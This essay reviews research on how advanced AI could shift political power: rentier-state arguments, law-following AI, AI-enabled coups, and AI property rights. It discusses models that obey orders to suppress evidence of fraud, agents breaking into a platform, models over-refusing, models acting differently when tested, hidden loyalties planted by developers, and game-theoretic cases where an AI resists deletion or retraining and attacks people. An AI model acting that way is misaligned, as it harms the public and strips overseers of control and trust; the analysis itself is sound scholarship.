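Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make a similar case in *The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 series of essays named after the resource curse. They argue that governments and companies that earn their money from AI will stop investing in people, just as some oil states neglected every other source of income. Their remedies include spreading the benefits and control of AI widely and strengthening democratic institutions before human work loses its value.

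*Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing the use of AI models, also urges governments to pass such a tax early, before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. Norway's history supports acting early. But the paper wrongly states that most citizens of oil states such as Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Gulf governments have generally provided well for their citizens, though much less well for the foreigners who do most of the work. The Gulf states are the closest parallel, and their example suggests that people might live comfortably under a government they could not remove, but only as long as it chose to pay for their comfort.

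### Goldstein and Salib's reply

Goldstein and Salib think the comparison with oil states is mistaken. They point out that Beblawi's theory requires income from abroad, since he wrote that internal rent, "even substantial", does not make a rentier economy. Gulf governments own the oil and sell it to foreigners, so they need no taxes to collect its value. In a country with private AI companies, citizens would own the AI and the government would have to tax them. If the owners refused to pay or stopped production, the government would lose revenue, as it would today if workers went on strike.

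They also argue that, besides preventing hunger, redistributing a large share of the wealth to ordinary people would keep them as the economy's main customers, so companies would have to make what they want. People could use part of the money to buy shares in AI companies, which would spread ownership and make the government dependent on more of its citizens. Tax policy therefore partly determines how widely people own AI. Goldstein and Salib complain that Kulveit and colleagues say little about who would own the technology.

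They also do not accept that human work will necessarily lose its value. If computing power is scarce and AI systems are used for very valuable tasks, employers may still pay people well to do the rest. Some customers may prefer to deal with a person. But wages could fall below what people need to live if AI competes with them for energy or land.

If ownership turned out to be narrow, Goldstein and Salib would rely on selectorate theory, which Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and co-authors set out in 2003. The theory assumes that leaders want to stay in power. The selectorate is everyone with a say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support is enough to keep the leader in power. The winning coalition is about half of the voters in a democracy, but it might be only a few generals in a military dictatorship.

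The size of the coalition a leader depends on affects how he spends money. He can keep ten generals loyal with cash, but if he needs half the voters, public services are a cheaper way to win them. Lizzeri and Persico used the same reasoning to link Britain's wider franchise to its spending on sewers and clean water.

The size of the coalition relative to the number of people who could join it also matters. In an autocracy where many people could join a small coalition, a supporter who deserts the leader can easily be left out of the next one. He therefore stays loyal for a modest reward, and the leader can keep more for himself. In a democracy, a voter who changes sides has about an even chance of being on the winning side next time, so the leader has to offer more to keep his support.

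This theory does not depend on where the money comes from. Goldstein and Salib argue that even if a single private company owned all the AI, politicians who needed the support of half the voters would tax, regulate or expropriate it and share the proceeds. The owners would be a tiny minority of voters. Growth might suffer, but the arrangement would be stable because most voters would gain from it. Goldstein and Salib note that democracies already tax the largest incomes at high rates, and cite Norway as a country whose government controls great resource wealth and still responds to its voters.

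### Where the reply is weakest

Goldstein and Salib quote Beblawi correctly, but his reason for excluding internal rent gives their argument less support. He thought a country could not live on internal rent without a strong productive sector, so it would need a class of producers as well as rentiers. That class limits the state, but an economy run by AI could have a strong productive sector without it. The income would be domestic, as Goldstein and Salib require, but very few people might be involved in earning it, as in Kuwait. For a country with leading AI companies, much of the income might also come from customers abroad.

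The owners' power to withhold taxes protects other citizens only if many citizens are owners. If five companies paid most of the country's taxes, the government would have to listen to them, and they might use that power to obtain lower taxes or weaker regulation. They could also threaten to move their profits to another country, much as Standard Oil moved its legal home to New Jersey. Goldstein and Salib answer that voters could expropriate such a company. That may be true of a company with few political allies, but a government that can easily seize a company has little to fear from its refusal to pay taxes. Only voters would then be left to check the government. Whether governments would respect anyone's ownership of AI is a separate dispute.

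Selectorate theory explains what a leader does when he needs the support of half the voters to stay in office, but it takes that need as given. Kulveit and colleagues worry about what keeps him dependent on voters, since a leader can also stay in office by cancelling an election or arresting his rivals. For example, Hitler's government needed a large winning coalition in March 1933 and a much smaller one by the summer.

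The oil studies support Goldstein and Salib on this point, since oil has not usually destroyed established democracies. But many of those democracies, like Norway, still took most of their revenue from taxpayers, and all of them needed human soldiers and officials. No democracy has yet faced the situation Kulveit and colleagues describe.

### What a strike would cost

To illustrate the disagreement, suppose a government has a yearly revenue of 100. Today a general strike would cost it 60, because the strike would cut the wages, sales and profits that it taxes. The government would therefore give way on any demand that cost less than 60, such as a health service costing 25. Real strikers would usually get less than this, because they lose their wages while they hold out.

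Now suppose that AI companies pay 80 of the 100 and that the same strike would cost only 5. The government can refuse the health service and be 20 better off. The workers are as organised and determined as before, but their strike no longer threatens most of the revenue. Whoever controls the AI companies can now make that threat instead.

Broad ownership could restore citizens' leverage. If ordinary citizens controlled companies that paid 55 of the 80, they could again threaten the government with a loss of 60.

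| Source of most revenue | Loss citizens can threaten as workers | Loss citizens can threaten as owners | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human work | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| AI companies with few owners | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| AI companies with many owners | 5 | 55 | 60 |

Broad ownership of companies gives citizens leverage over their government only if it includes control. Norwegians collectively own their oil fund, but no group of them can stop its payments to the government. Small shareholders would need a way to act together, as workers do through unions, and would have to give up income while the companies were idle. Ownership might also become concentrated. According to Beblawi, when Kuwait's government reserved shares in new companies for every citizen, many people who did not want the shares sold their rights to others.

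An election can give the government a reason to provide the health service even though a strike would cost it only 5. Suppose that refusing would raise its chance of losing the next election by 30 percentage points. Losing office would mean losing control of the whole 100, so refusing would cost it 30 on average, more than the 25 it would save. This is Goldstein and Salib's argument, and it holds as long as the election takes place.

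But the government could also cancel the election. If citizens responded with a general strike, cancelling it would cost the government 60 today, so providing the health service for 25 would still be the cheapest choice. Once AI companies paid most of the tax and had few owners, cancelling the election would cost only 5, so the vote would protect people least when they had little else to protect them.

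The figure of 5 includes only lost tax. To cancel an election, a government also needs soldiers and officials to cooperate, and too few officials cooperated with Kapp in 1920.

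## AI in place of soldiers and officials: proposals for AI that obeys the law

Kapp failed in 1920 partly because officials, bankers and railway workers would not work for him. A ruler whose officials and soldiers were AI systems might never face such refusal. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) describes dependence on a "diverse and imperfectly loyal" workforce as a significant safeguard against tyranny. An elected leader who wants to become a dictator needs the army, the police and the civil service, and some of their members may refuse. American civil servants, like soldiers, can lawfully refuse some unlawful orders, though the extent of their right is unclear. Unlike AI systems, officials who break the law also risk prison or a lawsuit.

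AI would also make refusals less varied. Suppose that 1,000 police officers receive an unlawful order, that each has a 20 per cent chance of refusing, and that the order fails if 150 refuse. If the officers decide independently, about 200 will refuse and the order will almost certainly fail. Now suppose that the order goes to 1,000 copies of one AI model, which also has a 20 per cent chance of refusing. If all the copies respond alike, the order has an 80 per cent chance of succeeding. Real officers watch each other and so don't decide independently, but they differ far more than copies of a model do. The similarity between copies would be an advantage if the model reliably refused unlawful orders, because every copy would then refuse.

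### Armies and democracy

Tucker's account of Greek infantry and firearms follows the old theory that people gain political power when rulers need them to fight. Aristotle linked cavalry, which only the rich could afford, to oligarchy, and light infantry and navies to democracy. The forum post *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* adds that autocracies could supply armoured horsemen more easily than democracies could, and so had the advantage until firearms spread. The post suggests that intelligent, mass-produced weapons could return the advantage to autocracies, because a government could make them without popular support, and robot soldiers might carry out orders that people would refuse.

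Commenters disputed the history. One argued that political rights went to a class of well-trained men with some wealth, such as the heavy infantry of Athens, rather than to the untrained masses. Another gave more credit to the poorer citizens who rowed Athenian warships. A third pointed out that longbows, pikes and guns had ended the dominance of mounted knights by about 1500, when Europe had very little democracy.

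The objection about timing is serious, and Hitler and Stalin strengthen it, since both raised huge conscript armies in the twentieth century without giving their soldiers a real vote. A ruler's need for soldiers is clearly not enough to produce democracy. Still, soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and a ruler has to allow for this. That possibility is part of what gives a revolt any value in Acemoglu and Robinson's model of the franchise.

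Another reader doubted that robots would free rulers from the need for consent, arguing that no number of robots could protect a mine from a hostile population unless the ruler was willing to kill or expel everyone nearby. Others replied that rulers would need the population less if their wealth came from raw materials and machines. The first reader is probably right about a country whose economy depends on its people's work, but the argument weakens as machines take over that work.

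### AI-enabled coups

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine the threat from inside a state or company in *AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025). One danger is AI openly loyal to a single leader. A head of state could replace officials and soldiers with systems that obeyed only him, and use them to stay in office after losing an election.

A hidden loyalty would be harder to notice. Someone who helps develop a system could make it secretly serve him, and it might work normally in an army or ministry until he wanted to use it. Davidson and co-authors also warn about exclusive access, where a few people in a company or government could keep the strongest systems for themselves and use them to plan, persuade or design weapons faster than anyone who might oppose them.

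A rule that AI must obey the law most directly addresses AI that is openly loyal to a leader. To find a hidden loyalty, independent experts would have to inspect the system and how its developers trained it. The remedy for exclusive access is to share AI more widely, for example by giving legislatures and courts systems about as capable as the executive's.

### What law-following AI would do

O'Keefe and colleagues propose law-following AI, built to refuse unlawful actions even when its user or owner orders them. It would otherwise loyally do what its user asked. It would also refuse to use illegal means for a lawful purpose. This matters because AI agents can break the law without being ordered to, as OpenAI's did when they broke into the Hugging Face platform in July 2026.

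The duty would cover the central parts of constitutional and criminal law and the basic rules on compensating people for harm, but perhaps not minor rules such as those against jaywalking. Earlier writers imagined programmers translating each law into computer code. O'Keefe and colleagues think this is no longer necessary, because AI systems can now read statutes and court decisions and look up changes to them.

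Under this proposal, the law would treat an AI agent as a "legal actor", with duties but without the rights of a legal person. People would still be liable. A legislature could make developers, owners or users pay for harm that a lawless system caused, or fine them even if it had harmed nobody. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports two objections from legal scholars who met in Cambridge in August 2025. Some feared that giving duties to AI would draw attention away from its developers. Others thought a court could not fairly judge whether an AI had broken the law unless the AI had some rights, such as a right to appeal.

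Liability works less well against governments. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a prison warden who punishes a rude prisoner by forging a doctor's note that stops his medicine, which permanently damages his sight. Even in an American state with strong immunity from lawsuits, the prisoner can sue the warden under a federal civil rights law. If an AI system ran the prison and did the same thing, he could not sue anyone, because the federal law applies only to a "person", the state is immune, and the medical staff did not know the note was false.

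They therefore want governments to test AI systems before giving them sensitive work, much as the FBI generally rejects applicants with felony convictions. Courts could also cancel official orders that came from a lawless system. O'Keefe and colleagues don't rule out barring AI from such jobs, but they expect it to improve public services and think officials may need it to supervise other AI. They also expect competition from foreign governments to make abstaining difficult.

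### An order to clear a square

Suppose several thousand people gather peacefully in a square in the capital to protest the postponement of an election. The law lets the police disperse a crowd only if it is violent or about to become violent, and only after a warning. The interior minister orders the AI system that directs the city's police to clear the square anyway.

The system might be what O'Keefe and colleagues call an "AI henchman", which obeys the law only when breaking it would hurt its user. It would weigh the minister's gain against his risk. Suppose he values clearing the square at 10 and losing a court case at minus 40. If he has a 10 per cent chance of losing in court, his expected loss is 4 and the henchman clears the square. If the chance is 50 per cent, his expected loss is 20 and it advises him not to. The protesters therefore have least protection from a minister who has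 already captured the courts.

An AI that acted on moral principles would probably refuse, because the protest is peaceful. But its developer would usually have chosen those principles, and citizens who disagreed with them could not vote the developer out. The AI might also refuse to help against a violent crowd whose cause fit its principles. O'Keefe and colleagues prefer law partly because elected legislatures make it and courts can settle disputes about its meaning.

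A law-following AI would check whether the crowd was violent, find that it was not, and refuse. It could still direct traffic around the square. If the crowd began attacking people, the AI would help the police disperse it after a warning, whatever the protest was about.

| Situation | AI henchman | AI with its developer's morals | Law-following AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peaceful crowd, weak courts | Clears the square | Probably refuses | Refuses |
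| Peaceful crowd, strong courts | Probably declines | Probably refuses | Refuses |
| Violent crowd with a cause the developer favours | Clears the square | May refuse | Helps after a warning |
| Peaceful crowd, after parliament has validly banned the protest | Clears the square | Probably refuses | May clear the square |

Each of these systems depends on the information it receives. A police officer at a protest can see that the crowd is peaceful, but an AI that relied on a ministry's cameras and reports might accept a false claim of violence. This is a reason to keep some people in the chain of command even if the AI follows the law.

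### When the law is bad or unclear

The main weakness of law-following AI is that a leader who controls the legislature can change the law before giving it orders, for example by passing a valid ban on protest. Hitler changed the law with the Enabling Act, and an AI that obeyed German law as most judges then understood it would have kept serving him.

O'Keefe and colleagues reply that they do not expect obedience to the law to be enough, and they leave room for AI to reason about morality as well. Kolt's *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) considers AI that would treat the law as a standard for its own conduct, an attitude the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called the "internal point of view". Such an AI might respect a law's purpose as well as its wording, and so refuse to help destroy the constitution through a series of formally lawful steps. But an AI that free to interpret a law's purpose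 would come close to acting on its own morals, with the drawbacks O'Keefe and colleagues wanted to avoid. Kolt also doubts that developers could easily distinguish real acceptance of the law from behaviour that merely looks lawful.

In other cases the law is unclear, and an AI could predict how a court would rule, as long as it did not count on bribing the judge or obtaining a pardon. But many rules that bind a president never come before a court. An American president can also issue interpretations of the law that bind the executive branch. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether Congress could require the government's AI to reject such an interpretation.

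The 2025 scenario *AI 2027* suggests that military AI could stay out of a constitutional crisis and leave it to human soldiers. This would work only while enough human soldiers remained. Staying out can also favour one side, as the German army's inaction favoured Wolfgang Kapp's coup attempt in 1920.

### Room for disobedience

Kolt worries about "perfect enforcement", in which AI detects and punishes even minor offences. People could no longer resist an unjust law by breaking it openly, and anyone who wanted to challenge a law might be punished before a court heard them. O'Keefe and colleagues add in their workshop report that people often resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as traffic laws. Legislators write some rules expecting officials to apply them selectively, and automatic compliance could make those rules much harsher.

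British history lends this objection some support. Under the Combination Acts, an AI that strictly followed the law would have refused to help workers organise for higher wages, and some of the pressure for reform came from people who broke the law. Current models may already be too strict. *Blind Refusal* (2026) reports that language models refuse to help users evade unjust, absurd and illegitimate rules.

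However, an AI that will not break the law does not have to report or punish people who do. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that legal systems need some disobedience to develop, and they do not want AI to follow every law perfectly. They also argue that if private AI agents reliably obeyed the law, the police would have less reason to watch the people who used them. The case for strict obedience is strongest when AI exercises the power of the state. A reasonable policy would bind the police's AI tightly and give citizens' AI more freedom. Binding citizens' AI strictly while letting the government's AI break the law would leave people worse off than having no rule at all.

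### Who decides what the law means

If most officials were copies of a few models, whoever decided how those models interpret the law would gain great power. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a single federal judge whose ruling changed the behaviour of every law-following AI in the United States. Even an honest judge could do a lot of damage with one mistaken or eccentric ruling. They suggest that disputes over how these AIs interpret the law first go to a panel of judges chosen at random from around the country.

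Kolt is also concerned about the companies that build the models. A "legal monoculture" could develop if the same few models helped to draft laws, decide cases and enforce the results, because a bias in one model would affect all three. A company could also direct its AI to enforce some laws and ignore others. AI systems may also influence the rules that govern them. For example, Anthropic's constitution, which describes how its Claude models should behave, lists several Claude models as authors alongside five employees.

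Public bodies could write part of these documents instead. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in February 2026 that all AI models could in principle have constitutions that began with the same special section. Kolt suggests that this section could require obedience to the law. Having a legislature write the section would be an improvement, because voters can replace a legislature more easily than they can replace a company's management. But it would also give a leader who had captured the legislature a single text to change.

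### What developers' own rules say

Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 gives a reason similar to the one in *Law-Following AI*: people who seized power illegitimately in the past needed many others to help them. Claude is therefore meant to refuse such help, even to Anthropic, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. Helping anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society is one of the few things the constitution prohibits absolutely. To judge whether power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether someone gained it by a fair process, whether courts, elections or other checks still apply to it, and whether its holder acts openly.

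OpenAI's 2026 rules prohibit the erosion of civic participation, according to *PowerBench* (2026), a test of how AI models respond to people seeking power. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, also requires them to comply with applicable laws. Anthropic relies more on moral judgement, and Kolt points out that obedience to the law is not among the absolute rules in Anthropic's constitution. Relying on moral judgement could help against a takeover by legal means, but it leaves the company to decide what counts as legitimate.

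These rules are not very credible as commitments, because a company can rewrite its own rules. Anthropic's constitution also covers only the Claude models on general release, and it says that some specialised models do not fully fit it. A government that wanted AI for its army or police might well ask for a specialised model.

### Do models refuse unlawful orders?

Experimental results vary widely with the order given and the model tested. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) describes a study in which Mavi and colleagues gave models unlawful targeting orders and measured whether they followed the law by whether they refused. The paper argues that tests should also cover less obvious decisions, since in a real war an unlawful attack may look like one of several reasonable options.

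Models differed sharply when an employer gave the order. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) tested each model ten times in a scenario where a chief executive told an AI agent to suppress evidence of fraud and violence. Claude Sonnet 3.5, Claude Sonnet 4, and OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.2 refused every time. Grok-4 obeyed in five runs, DeepSeek v3.2 in nine and GLM 4.7 in all ten. DeepSeek's model usually wrote in its reasoning that it was covering up fraud and violence. The test used a single scenario, and developers have since released newer models, but chance cannot explain a gap between zero and ten out of ten. Evidently, only some developers had built models that would refuse this kind of order.

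*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) tested whether twelve models acting as purchasing assistants for a company would follow an environmental rule on large purchases when the certified suppliers cost nearly twice as much as the others. Under identical conditions, the compliance rates of the most and least obedient models differed by 46 percentage points. Demands from managers, financial incentives, pressure from employees and information about what other companies had done each caused many violations. Neither the models' scores on standard tests nor their developers' accounts of the training predicted which ones would comply. A government would therefore have to test the particular model it planned to use.

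An agent can also break the law while carrying out an innocent request. *EU-Agent-Bench* (Lichkovski and Ibrahim, 2025) tests for this with harmless requests that an agent can fulfil either lawfully or unlawfully under European rules on matters such as data protection and discrimination. It also examines whether giving the agent the text of the law helps.

*PowerBench* comes closest to the problem of coups. It measures how much a model helps a user who wants to shift power, and whether that help varies with the user's nationality or language, who the request would affect, and whether a person or another AI agent is asking. A model that refused to help one country's generals but helped another's would fail the requirement of generality, however often it refused overall.

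Kolt notes that AI agents often recognise when someone is testing them and then behave differently, which complicates all such tests. A model that refuses every unlawful order in an experiment might still obey one from a real minister.

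## Property rights once AI outperforms people

AI that reliably followed the law would respect people's property. Some writers doubt that developers will always manage to build such AI, and ask whether AI systems with their own goals might still respect property because doing so served those goals better. Property would then be a self-enforcing rule.

The debate mixes three questions: whether people would keep what they own once AI did nearly all work better than they could, whether AI systems should own property themselves, and whether either arrangement would leave people in control. The answers can differ. Kuwaitis, for example, have kept their houses and savings under rulers they cannot remove. A society might also make peace with AI systems by letting them own property, but some decades later those systems might own most of the society's property.

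### Why both sides might attack

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue those who harm them, as corporations already can. The aim is to protect people, so the proposal does not depend on whether AI can suffer. It covers AI systems that have goals partly in conflict with people's, can anticipate what people will do, and are moderately powerful, meaning they could win or lose a fight with humanity.

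Under present law, a company owns its AI and may delete or retrain it at will. If the AI shares 40 per cent of the company's goals, the company would rather have one that shares 80 per cent. The AI cannot pursue its own goals after deletion, so it has a reason to resist. Police and governments would side with the company, which gives the AI a reason to disable them too.

Salib and Goldstein model this as a game. Each side can either leave the other alone or attack, which means trying to disable the other permanently. If people shut an AI down or retrain it, that counts as an attack.

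| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| **AI leaves people alone** | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If people attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If people leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. The AI does better by attacking in either case, and people also do better by attacking, whatever the AI does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although peace would have given them 3,000 each.

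Only the order of the numbers matters, and that order assumes that the winner takes whatever survives, fighting destroys wealth, two attacks destroy more than one, and striking first is better than having to defend. The game also treats humanity as one player and AI as another, although companies and governments compete with each other and AI systems might too. Salib and Goldstein accept that other games could describe the situation, and chose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape. The table therefore shows why war could happen, but is weak evidence that war is likely.

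Threatening to punish a hostile AI would not help, because it already expects deletion. People could instead promise not to delete it, while making it work for them. If this gave the AI 1,500 and people 3,500, the AI would obey, since attacking would bring it only 1,000. But a small change in the numbers would make this arrangement fail. If a successful surprise attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, people have only 3,999 to share. They must give the AI more than 1,000 to stop it attacking, which leaves them with less than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. People would also gain by breaking such a promise, so the AI would expect them to break it, as London's lenders learned to expect of the Stuarts.

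### How trade changes the game

Humans and AIs could not rely on a contract never to attack each other, because after a successful attack there would be no court left to enforce it. But courts can enforce small contracts, such as one in which an AI designs a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it likes.

Suppose a seller has something worth 1 to her and 6 to a buyer, who has agreed to pay 3. If both keep the bargain, each ends up with 3. Without a court, whoever cheats gets 5 and the victim gets nothing, so neither risks the trade and each stays at 1. If a court makes cheats pay compensation, a cheat gets only 2, so both sides do better by being honest.

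Contract rights would be of little use to an AI whose owner could take its earnings, so Salib and Goldstein add the right to own property. They also add the right to sue in tort, that is, over deliberate or careless harm, because otherwise people could threaten to destroy an AI unless it accepted a bad bargain.

Each side earns 3 from every honest trade, while a successful attack earns the attacker 5,000 once and ends all trade. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001, which is more than a successful attack would have brought.

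This calculation treats a trade far in the future as worth as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting the future would, in general, only raise the number of trades required, but that is true only if the discount is tiny. If each trade is worth 1 per cent less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3 ÷ 0.01, or 300, so attacking always yields more. The series is worth more than 5,000 only if the discount is below 0.06 per cent per trade. Two sides that traded millions of times a year could easily meet that condition. The outcome depends on how much they trade compared with how much an attacker could seize.

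Trade must also have no known end. If both sides knew which trade would be the last, each would plan to attack then, which would give each a reason to attack slightly earlier than the other.

Even then, war remains possible. An AI that expects an attack still does better by attacking, since it would otherwise end up with nothing. Salib and Goldstein therefore want to grant the rights before AI is dangerous. People could take everything a weak AI produced, so paying it would be a costly way of showing that they meant to go on trading.

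History offers some support for this. Salib and Goldstein cite research finding less religious violence today in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a long history of trading with each other. In an experiment, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for parties that favoured peace. A 1999 review of research on trade and war found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as with conflict. But Britain and Germany were major trading partners when they went to war in 1914. All this evidence also comes from people who had roughly similar abilities and could expect to stay useful to each other.

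### What people could still sell

Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal no longer protects anyone once people have nothing to sell that AI would buy. They think comparative advantage could delay that point for a long time.

They give the example of Alice, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, needs an hour and charges $300. Alice is faster, but she still hires Betty because doing the return herself would cost her $500 in lost fees.

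An AI could be in Alice's position if its only goal were to discover prime numbers and it were better than people at everything, including maintaining its own computers. If it is short of computer chips, using some to control a repair robot means finding fewer primes. Paying a person to do the repairs leaves more chips free for mathematics, and people do not need those chips to live. But if it is short of energy, keeping a person alive takes energy that the AI could use better itself, so it would gain by taking over the power supply and leaving people with none.

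Property could also make an AI more dangerous, because it could spend its earnings on better hardware, weapons or political influence. Salib and Goldstein describe an AI of moderate power that accepts the rights and trades peacefully until it is strong enough to win a war with few losses, then attacks. People might have beaten it if the war had come earlier. Salib and Goldstein still favour the rights, because in their model a war would otherwise start at once. Someone who thinks an immediate war is less likely has more reason to worry about making AI rich.

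Some advocates of property rights for AI would attach duties to those rights. An AI could lose its money for improving itself without human supervision or for buying weapons or political influence, and it would have no right to copy itself freely. The size of a fine would depend on how much the offence helped the AI to escape control, even if it had harmed nobody yet. An AI with property has something to lose, so such fines could deter it. But the state would have to be able to collect them, and that would become harder as the AI grew stronger.

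### The fear of being next

In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi expects people eventually to live entirely on income from what they own. He thinks AI systems might leave that property alone even if they didn't want to buy anything from people, provided that they owned property too. Each AI system would see that if some could rob people, stronger ones might later rob it. Workers and investors would also stop producing things worth buying if they expected to lose what they produced.

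Assadi compares people's position with that of Alaska, whose private and state property is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could change the constitution to take it, and would win any war that followed. He thinks the main reason they do not is that nobody would feel their property was safe afterwards. But Alaskans are also fellow citizens, with relatives and business partners in every other state.

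In the AXRP podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Assadi's main evidence of what happens when property rights collapse is Soviet Russia between 1918 and 1921, when the Bolsheviks seized factories and took grain from peasants. He says industrial output fell by 80 per cent and the grain harvest by 40 per cent. Moscow and Petrograd lost almost 60 per cent of their people. Russia was also fighting a civil war in those years, so the seizures explain only part of the collapse. The Bolsheviks were also taking property from the people who produced the goods, and taking it from people who produced nothing would do much less direct damage.

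Daniel Filan, who interviewed Assadi, similarly argued that AI systems could agree to rob only owners who did no useful work, so every useful AI would know it was safe. Assadi replied that newer AI would eventually make today's useful systems obsolete. Those systems would then be living on their savings, as people were, and would regret having helped to set a rule that "the useless ones can be liquidated". The strongest AI might never become obsolete, but it would need weaker ones for routine jobs, and they might demand higher pay or stop working if they saw it rob people. Filan answered that the strongest AI could get rid of the weaker ones and run copies of itself on their computers.

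Assadi also argues that if AI systems could demand wages, developers would invest more in controlling what their systems want, because a developer could recover the cost of training an AI only by building it to want to pay the money back. Filan pointed out that a developer able to do that could presumably also build an AI that never robs anyone. Assadi accepts this for the first systems, which he expects to be easy to control. But he thinks their successors' goals could drift over many generations, and that property rights would matter more then.

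Assadi names three situations in which his argument fails. In one, a single AI becomes so powerful that it needs nobody else. He thought this could happen if AI rapidly improved its own software, and in an essay he last edited in January 2026, he put the chance of such rapid improvement at 5 to 10 per cent. In another, AI systems cooperate so well that they no longer need property rights to settle who gets what.

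The third situation is the most troubling because it requires neither a dominant AI nor perfect cooperation. AI systems could respect one another's property but not people's. The line between AI and people is easy to see, and no AI could ever end up on the human side of it, so taking people's property would not make AI systems fear for their own.

Assadi replies that most possible divisions in a society never lead to war. If many kinds of AI grew up working alongside people, the alliances in any conflict would probably be mixed. He thinks that denying AI systems any rights would unite them against people, and points to slave revolts, such as the one in Haiti, that ended in the killing of free people in general. Hanson's 2009 argument, which Assadi cites, also relied on machines and people sharing one body of law. This is a good reason not to write a division between AI and people into law,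 but a shared legal system cannot stop AI systems from making that division later, when people have much less to offer. Jewish owners in Nazi Germany had shared a legal system with their neighbours for generations, yet other owners still felt safe enough to buy Jewish businesses cheaply.

### Tasmania and the Cherokee

Assadi considers the British settlement of Tasmania the most plausible case he knows of a total expropriation that benefited those who carried it out. Settlers arrived in 1803 and took land without a treaty. By the early 1830s they had killed many Aboriginal Tasmanians in a war, and officials moved most of the survivors to Flinders Island, where disease killed many more.

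Assadi replies that the Tasmanian case was extreme. Rising seas had cut the Tasmanians off from Australia about 12,000 years earlier, and their technology was far simpler than that of the British. The two peoples shared no legal system, and in his view the Tasmanians had no authorities the British could have negotiated with. He concludes that AI is most likely to rob people if a separate and very powerful society of AI systems appears suddenly. He expects much less danger if many kinds of AI develop gradually inside existing companies and markets. He notes that the property of a man selling ice cream on a beach is safe from Amazon, even though Amazon is far better organised.

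Parts of this history are wrong. Thousands of descendants of the Aboriginal Tasmanians live in Tasmania today, though Assadi writes that they died out. The colonial government did negotiate with them, through George Augustus Robinson, who persuaded most of the survivors to leave and apparently let them believe they could return. They had no means of holding British officials to a promise.

The settlers' own property also stayed secure, as the objection about AI predicts. They had courts, land titles and contracts throughout, and no colonist had reason to expect to be treated as the Tasmanians had been.

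The Cherokee of the American South are a harder case for Assadi, because they were not isolated. They had treaties with the United States, and many had adopted their white neighbours' way of farming. In 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land. The army expelled most of the Cherokee anyway in 1838, and thousands died.

Assadi blames the expulsion of the Cherokee on racism and a government unable to keep white settlers off Cherokee land. He argues that it hurt Americans too, because other Native American peoples became less willing to trust American offers and the wars with them grew worse. He may be right about this harm, but it did not prevent the expulsion. White Americans went on buying and selling land with confidence, including Cherokee land that Georgia had given away by lottery. Treaties, trade and even a shared supreme court did not protect the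 Cherokee from a stronger society whose members could tell exactly whose property was at risk.

### What happened to the landowners

The essay *capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* argues that people would lose control even if they entered the age of AI owning everything and nobody stole from them. It compares them with the landowners who dominated Europe before industrialisation. Those landowners had most of the wealth and controlled the governments, so they should have been able to buy up the new industries. Yet they lost their dominance over the next one or two centuries, even in countries that had no revolution.

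According to the essay, factories and railways earned far more than farmland, but landowners knew little about them and could not tell which would succeed. Many industrialists started small and reinvested their profits, so they needed little of the landowners' money. Investors today have the same difficulty because ordinary share funds buy established companies and miss most new ones. Owners also depend on managers who know the business better than they do. If AI ran the companies, people might own them on paper but have little idea what the companies were doing.

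Some readers objected that the heirs of European nobles are still rich. Allen's figures for Britain suggest that the essay and its critics are both partly right, because landowners' share of national income fell while their income grew. Land's share, calculated as what remains after capital and labour, fell from about 20 per cent in the late eighteenth century to 10 per cent or less in the mid-nineteenth. But between 1780 and 1840 the population about doubled and output per worker rose, so the economy almost tripled. A tenth of the larger economy was worth nearly 50 per cent more than a fifth of the smaller one.

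Landowners lost more later, and not only to industrialists. From the late 1870s, cheap American grain pushed down farm rents. Voters also contributed to the decline, which took well over a century. In 1894 Parliament, which by then answered to a much wider electorate, introduced a new tax on estates at death of up to 8 per cent, and by 1919 it had raised the top rate to 40 per cent. The House of Lords, where landowners had long been able to block such laws, lost its veto over them in 1911.

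In the essay's example, the original owners keep 99 per cent of their share in each round of growth and newcomers take the rest, so the owners' share halves in 69 rounds. The essay estimates that established owners now keep less than half of the value in a growing economy. At that rate, their share would fall below 1 per cent in seven rounds. They would not necessarily become poorer. If their share halved in each round while the economy doubled, their wealth would stay the same. The essay predicts that most people will live better than they do now but lose nearly all their influence.

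AI systems with property rights would be among the newcomers. Suppose people own 100 units of wealth, AI systems own 1, and all wealth earns 10 per cent a year. People spend half of their return and AI systems reinvest all of theirs, so people's wealth grows by 5 per cent a year and the AI systems' by 10 per cent. The AI systems would own more than people after 99 years, without anyone having broken a law or a contract. If all wealth earned 50 per cent a year, this would take about 25 years.

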